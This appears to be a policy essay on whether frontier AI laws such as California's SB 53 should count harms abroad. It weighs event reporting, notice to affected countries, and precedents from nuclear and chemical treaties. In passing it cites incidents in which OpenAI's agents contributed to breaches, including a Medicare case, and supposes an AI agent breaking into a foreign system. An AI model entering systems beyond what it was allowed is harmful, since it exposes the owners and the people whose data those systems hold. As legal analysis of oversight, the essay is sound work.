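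*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues against broadening SB 53 and praises it for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is a weak objection to requiring reports of events, because a reportable event has already happened, and several involving OpenAI's agents occurred in 2026. It is a stronger objection to the capability trigger, because evidence that models help people make weapons in practice is still thin, and "substantial help" is open to argument. A legislature could make the term more precise by asking how many people the weapon might kill. That would bring back a casualty threshold, but one based on what the weapon can do, which doesn't depend on the country where it is used.

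Event-based reporting would have required OpenAI to disclose the Medicare breach, but only to California officials. LawAI would let those officials share reports with the federal government, other American states and developers exposed to the same weakness, but its list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments.

### Requiring notice to the affected country

A separate duty could send the information to the country that needs it:

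> A developer with reason to believe that its model contributed to a death, a serious injury or unauthorized access to a computer system in another country shall notify that country's contact point within 72 hours. If the contact point does not acknowledge the notice within 24 hours, the developer shall deliver it through that country's embassy.

The duty doesn't depend on how many people die at home, so it would apply to the 200 deaths even if the rest of the law ignored them. The foreign police would already know about the attack, but from the notice they would learn that a model had helped, what it had supplied and perhaps whether other users had asked for the same thing. A duty to give notice wouldn't by itself make the developer test for the risk beforehand.

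Victims can't always rely on the developer to disclose an attack first. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its agents' role five days later. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself, but Services Australia had not.

Nuclear safety provides the closest precedent. Governments adopted a convention in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster spread radiation across Europe. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify other states "forthwith" if an accident has caused, or may cause, a radioactive release across a border that could matter for their safety. The duty also covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction. It reverses the usual territorial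 limit, because an accident that threatens only the home country doesn't trigger it.

The notice must include the known or assumed cause, how the accident is likely to develop, and the protective measures under way. Each state must also keep a contact point available at all times. Such a contact point would have been useful in the Medicare case, in which OpenAI's email went unnoticed for more than a day.

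Agreement on AI could come quickly after a bad enough event. The nuclear convention took effect a month after its adoption, partly because it needed the consent of only three states. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties. But the convention places duties on governments, so an AI version would work only if national laws made developers tell their own governments first. The convention also sets no fines, and a state can opt out of binding arbitration and court rulings when it joins.

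The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in dangerous chemicals, offers a model for giving notice before any harm occurs. Governments adopted it in September 1998, and it took effect in February 2004, according to the WTO's *Rotterdam Convention* (1998). The text on Capacity4dev, a European Commission website, explains how it works.

1. The parties agree on a list of hazardous chemicals.
2. Each country has nine months to say whether it will accept imports of a listed chemical, refuse them or attach conditions.
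3. Exporting countries must make their companies comply with that decision within six months of learning of it.
4. A country that refuses imports must also stop domestic production for its own use, so that it can't use safety as an excuse to protect local firms.

A country that has banned or severely restricted a chemical at home must notify the importing country before the first export and once a year after that. If it hears nothing within 30 days, it must send a second notice and make reasonable efforts to ensure the importing country receives it. EU law applies its notice rules to exports to every country outside the Union, including those that haven't joined the treaty.

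Prior consent would work better for some AI exports than for others. A developer can withhold an online service from a country that refuses it, but has no shipment to stop once it releases a model's weights openly. A foreign government that wants to buy a model without filters would be consenting to its own purchase, so its consent may not protect its people. Consent would work best for sales to private companies in countries without a frontier AI law.

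Requiring notice is politically easier than it may sound. Congress already did so in the Toxic Substances Control Act, even though the Act doesn't address most harm abroad. A company that exports a chemical subject to certain American restrictions must tell the Environmental Protection Agency, which must then tell the importing country's government about the restriction.

The best objection is that some governments would misuse the notice. A report on the attack could identify a dissident who had asked the same model an innocent question, or describe a software flaw that an intelligence service could exploit. The chemicals treaty suggests a partial answer. It protects confidential information but lists some facts that no one may treat as confidential, including precautions, safety advice and summaries of toxicity tests. An AI rule could require developers to disclose the model's role and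 the kind of help it gave, but not users' names or working attack code. The home regulator could also be allowed to delay a notice to an abusive government, though this would give it a reason to delay embarrassing notices too.

### How the repairs compare

The table adds each repair, by itself, to a law that has a threshold of 50 and counts only domestic victims.

| Repair | 200 deaths abroad | 40 deaths abroad | An AI agent breaks into a foreign system and nobody is hurt | A model supplied only to a foreign government |
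|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that location doesn't matter | Count | Below the threshold | Not covered | Covered if the law adds the sentence on coverage |
| Delete the place words | Probably count | Below the threshold | Not covered | Covered only if the coverage clause loses its place words too |
| Count nationals abroad | Count only if more than 50 are nationals | Below the threshold | Not covered | No change |
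| Use capabilities and events | Developer must assess the capability and report the help it finds | Same | Developer must report it at home | Covered if the duty follows the developer |
| Notify the affected country | Its government learns of the model's role | Same | Its government learns of the breach | Covered if the duty follows the developer, though the customer may be the one notified |

The best choice depends on the law. California's definition already seems to count people everywhere, so event-based reporting and notice would add the most there. The EU has more to gain from deleting the territorial limit in its definition. A new federal law could state expressly from the start that deaths abroad count, which would be much easier than asking a court to infer it later.

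### The case for keeping a limit

Legislators answer to their own voters, and some would say they have no mandate to spend those voters' money protecting foreigners. A proposed ballot measure published by the California Attorney General bases the state's authority over AI companies on the harms they cause "to California residents". The Future of Life Institute's bill similarly relies on each state's power to protect public health, safety and economic welfare.

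But a frontier AI law regulates companies at home, and a legislature is responsible for what it lets them do to others. The American ban on bribing foreign officials rests on much the same idea. People in the foreign city also can't vote on how a developer in San Francisco is regulated, and their own government may have no practical power over it. The mandate argument is more persuasive when protecting foreigners requires a large sacrifice, such as delaying a valuable medical model to prevent deaths that would all occur elsewhere. Voters might reasonably refuse, and in that case the legislature should debate the limit and state it in the law, rather than let it result by accident from an adjective in the definition or an agency's habits.

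Evidence is harder to collect abroad. A Californian official can't compel a foreign hospital to hand over records, and a foreign government might exaggerate an AI model's role to hide its own failure to prevent an attack. This matters less for preventive duties, because the tests and safety plans are in the developer's offices. The attacker's conversations with a closed model are there too. LawAI wants California to be able to compel records and testimony, and to make developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years, which could also help foreign investigators. A reporting duty can also start when the developer has "reason to believe" that its model contributed.

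Counting deaths abroad could also bring a law into conflict with the laws of other countries. A developer might face different deadlines for reporting the same incident, or a privacy law that forbids it to disclose what another law requires. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services can recognize federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, even if they don't require a report to California. A legislature could reduce overlapping duties by letting regulators recognize foreign rules in the same way, and could excuse developers from making disclosures that another country's law prohibits.

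Military use is harder to handle. SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the US federal government but not that of other governments. If a foreign army used an American model in a strike that killed 60 people, a definition that counted deaths worldwide might classify the strike as a catastrophe even though the army's own government considered it lawful. Extending the exclusion to every government would avoid this dispute, but it would also exempt killings by a regime that had legalized killing its opponents. There may be no wording that satisfies both concerns. A legislature could limit the exclusion to acts that comply with international law, but a developer would struggle to judge compliance in advance.

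American states also face a constitutional problem, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce and leaves foreign policy mainly to the federal government. The Supreme Court reduced part of this problem in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although farmers in other states raised most of them, and it rejected the idea that the Constitution nearly always forbids state laws that control conduct outside the state. A duty on a San Francisco company to test its own model in San Francisco seems easier to defend than the pork ban.

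The greater risk is a conflict with federal foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, because the law interfered with the president's efforts to settle Holocaust-era claims through negotiation. A state law that required developers to notify foreign governments could similarly fail if it conflicted with federal policy, such as the talks between Washington and Beijing on AI incidents. California could reduce the risk by sending reports to the federal government, which SB 53 already permits, and leaving it to inform other countries. But the foreign city would hear about the model's role only if Washington chose to tell it, so a duty to notify other countries belongs in a federal statute.
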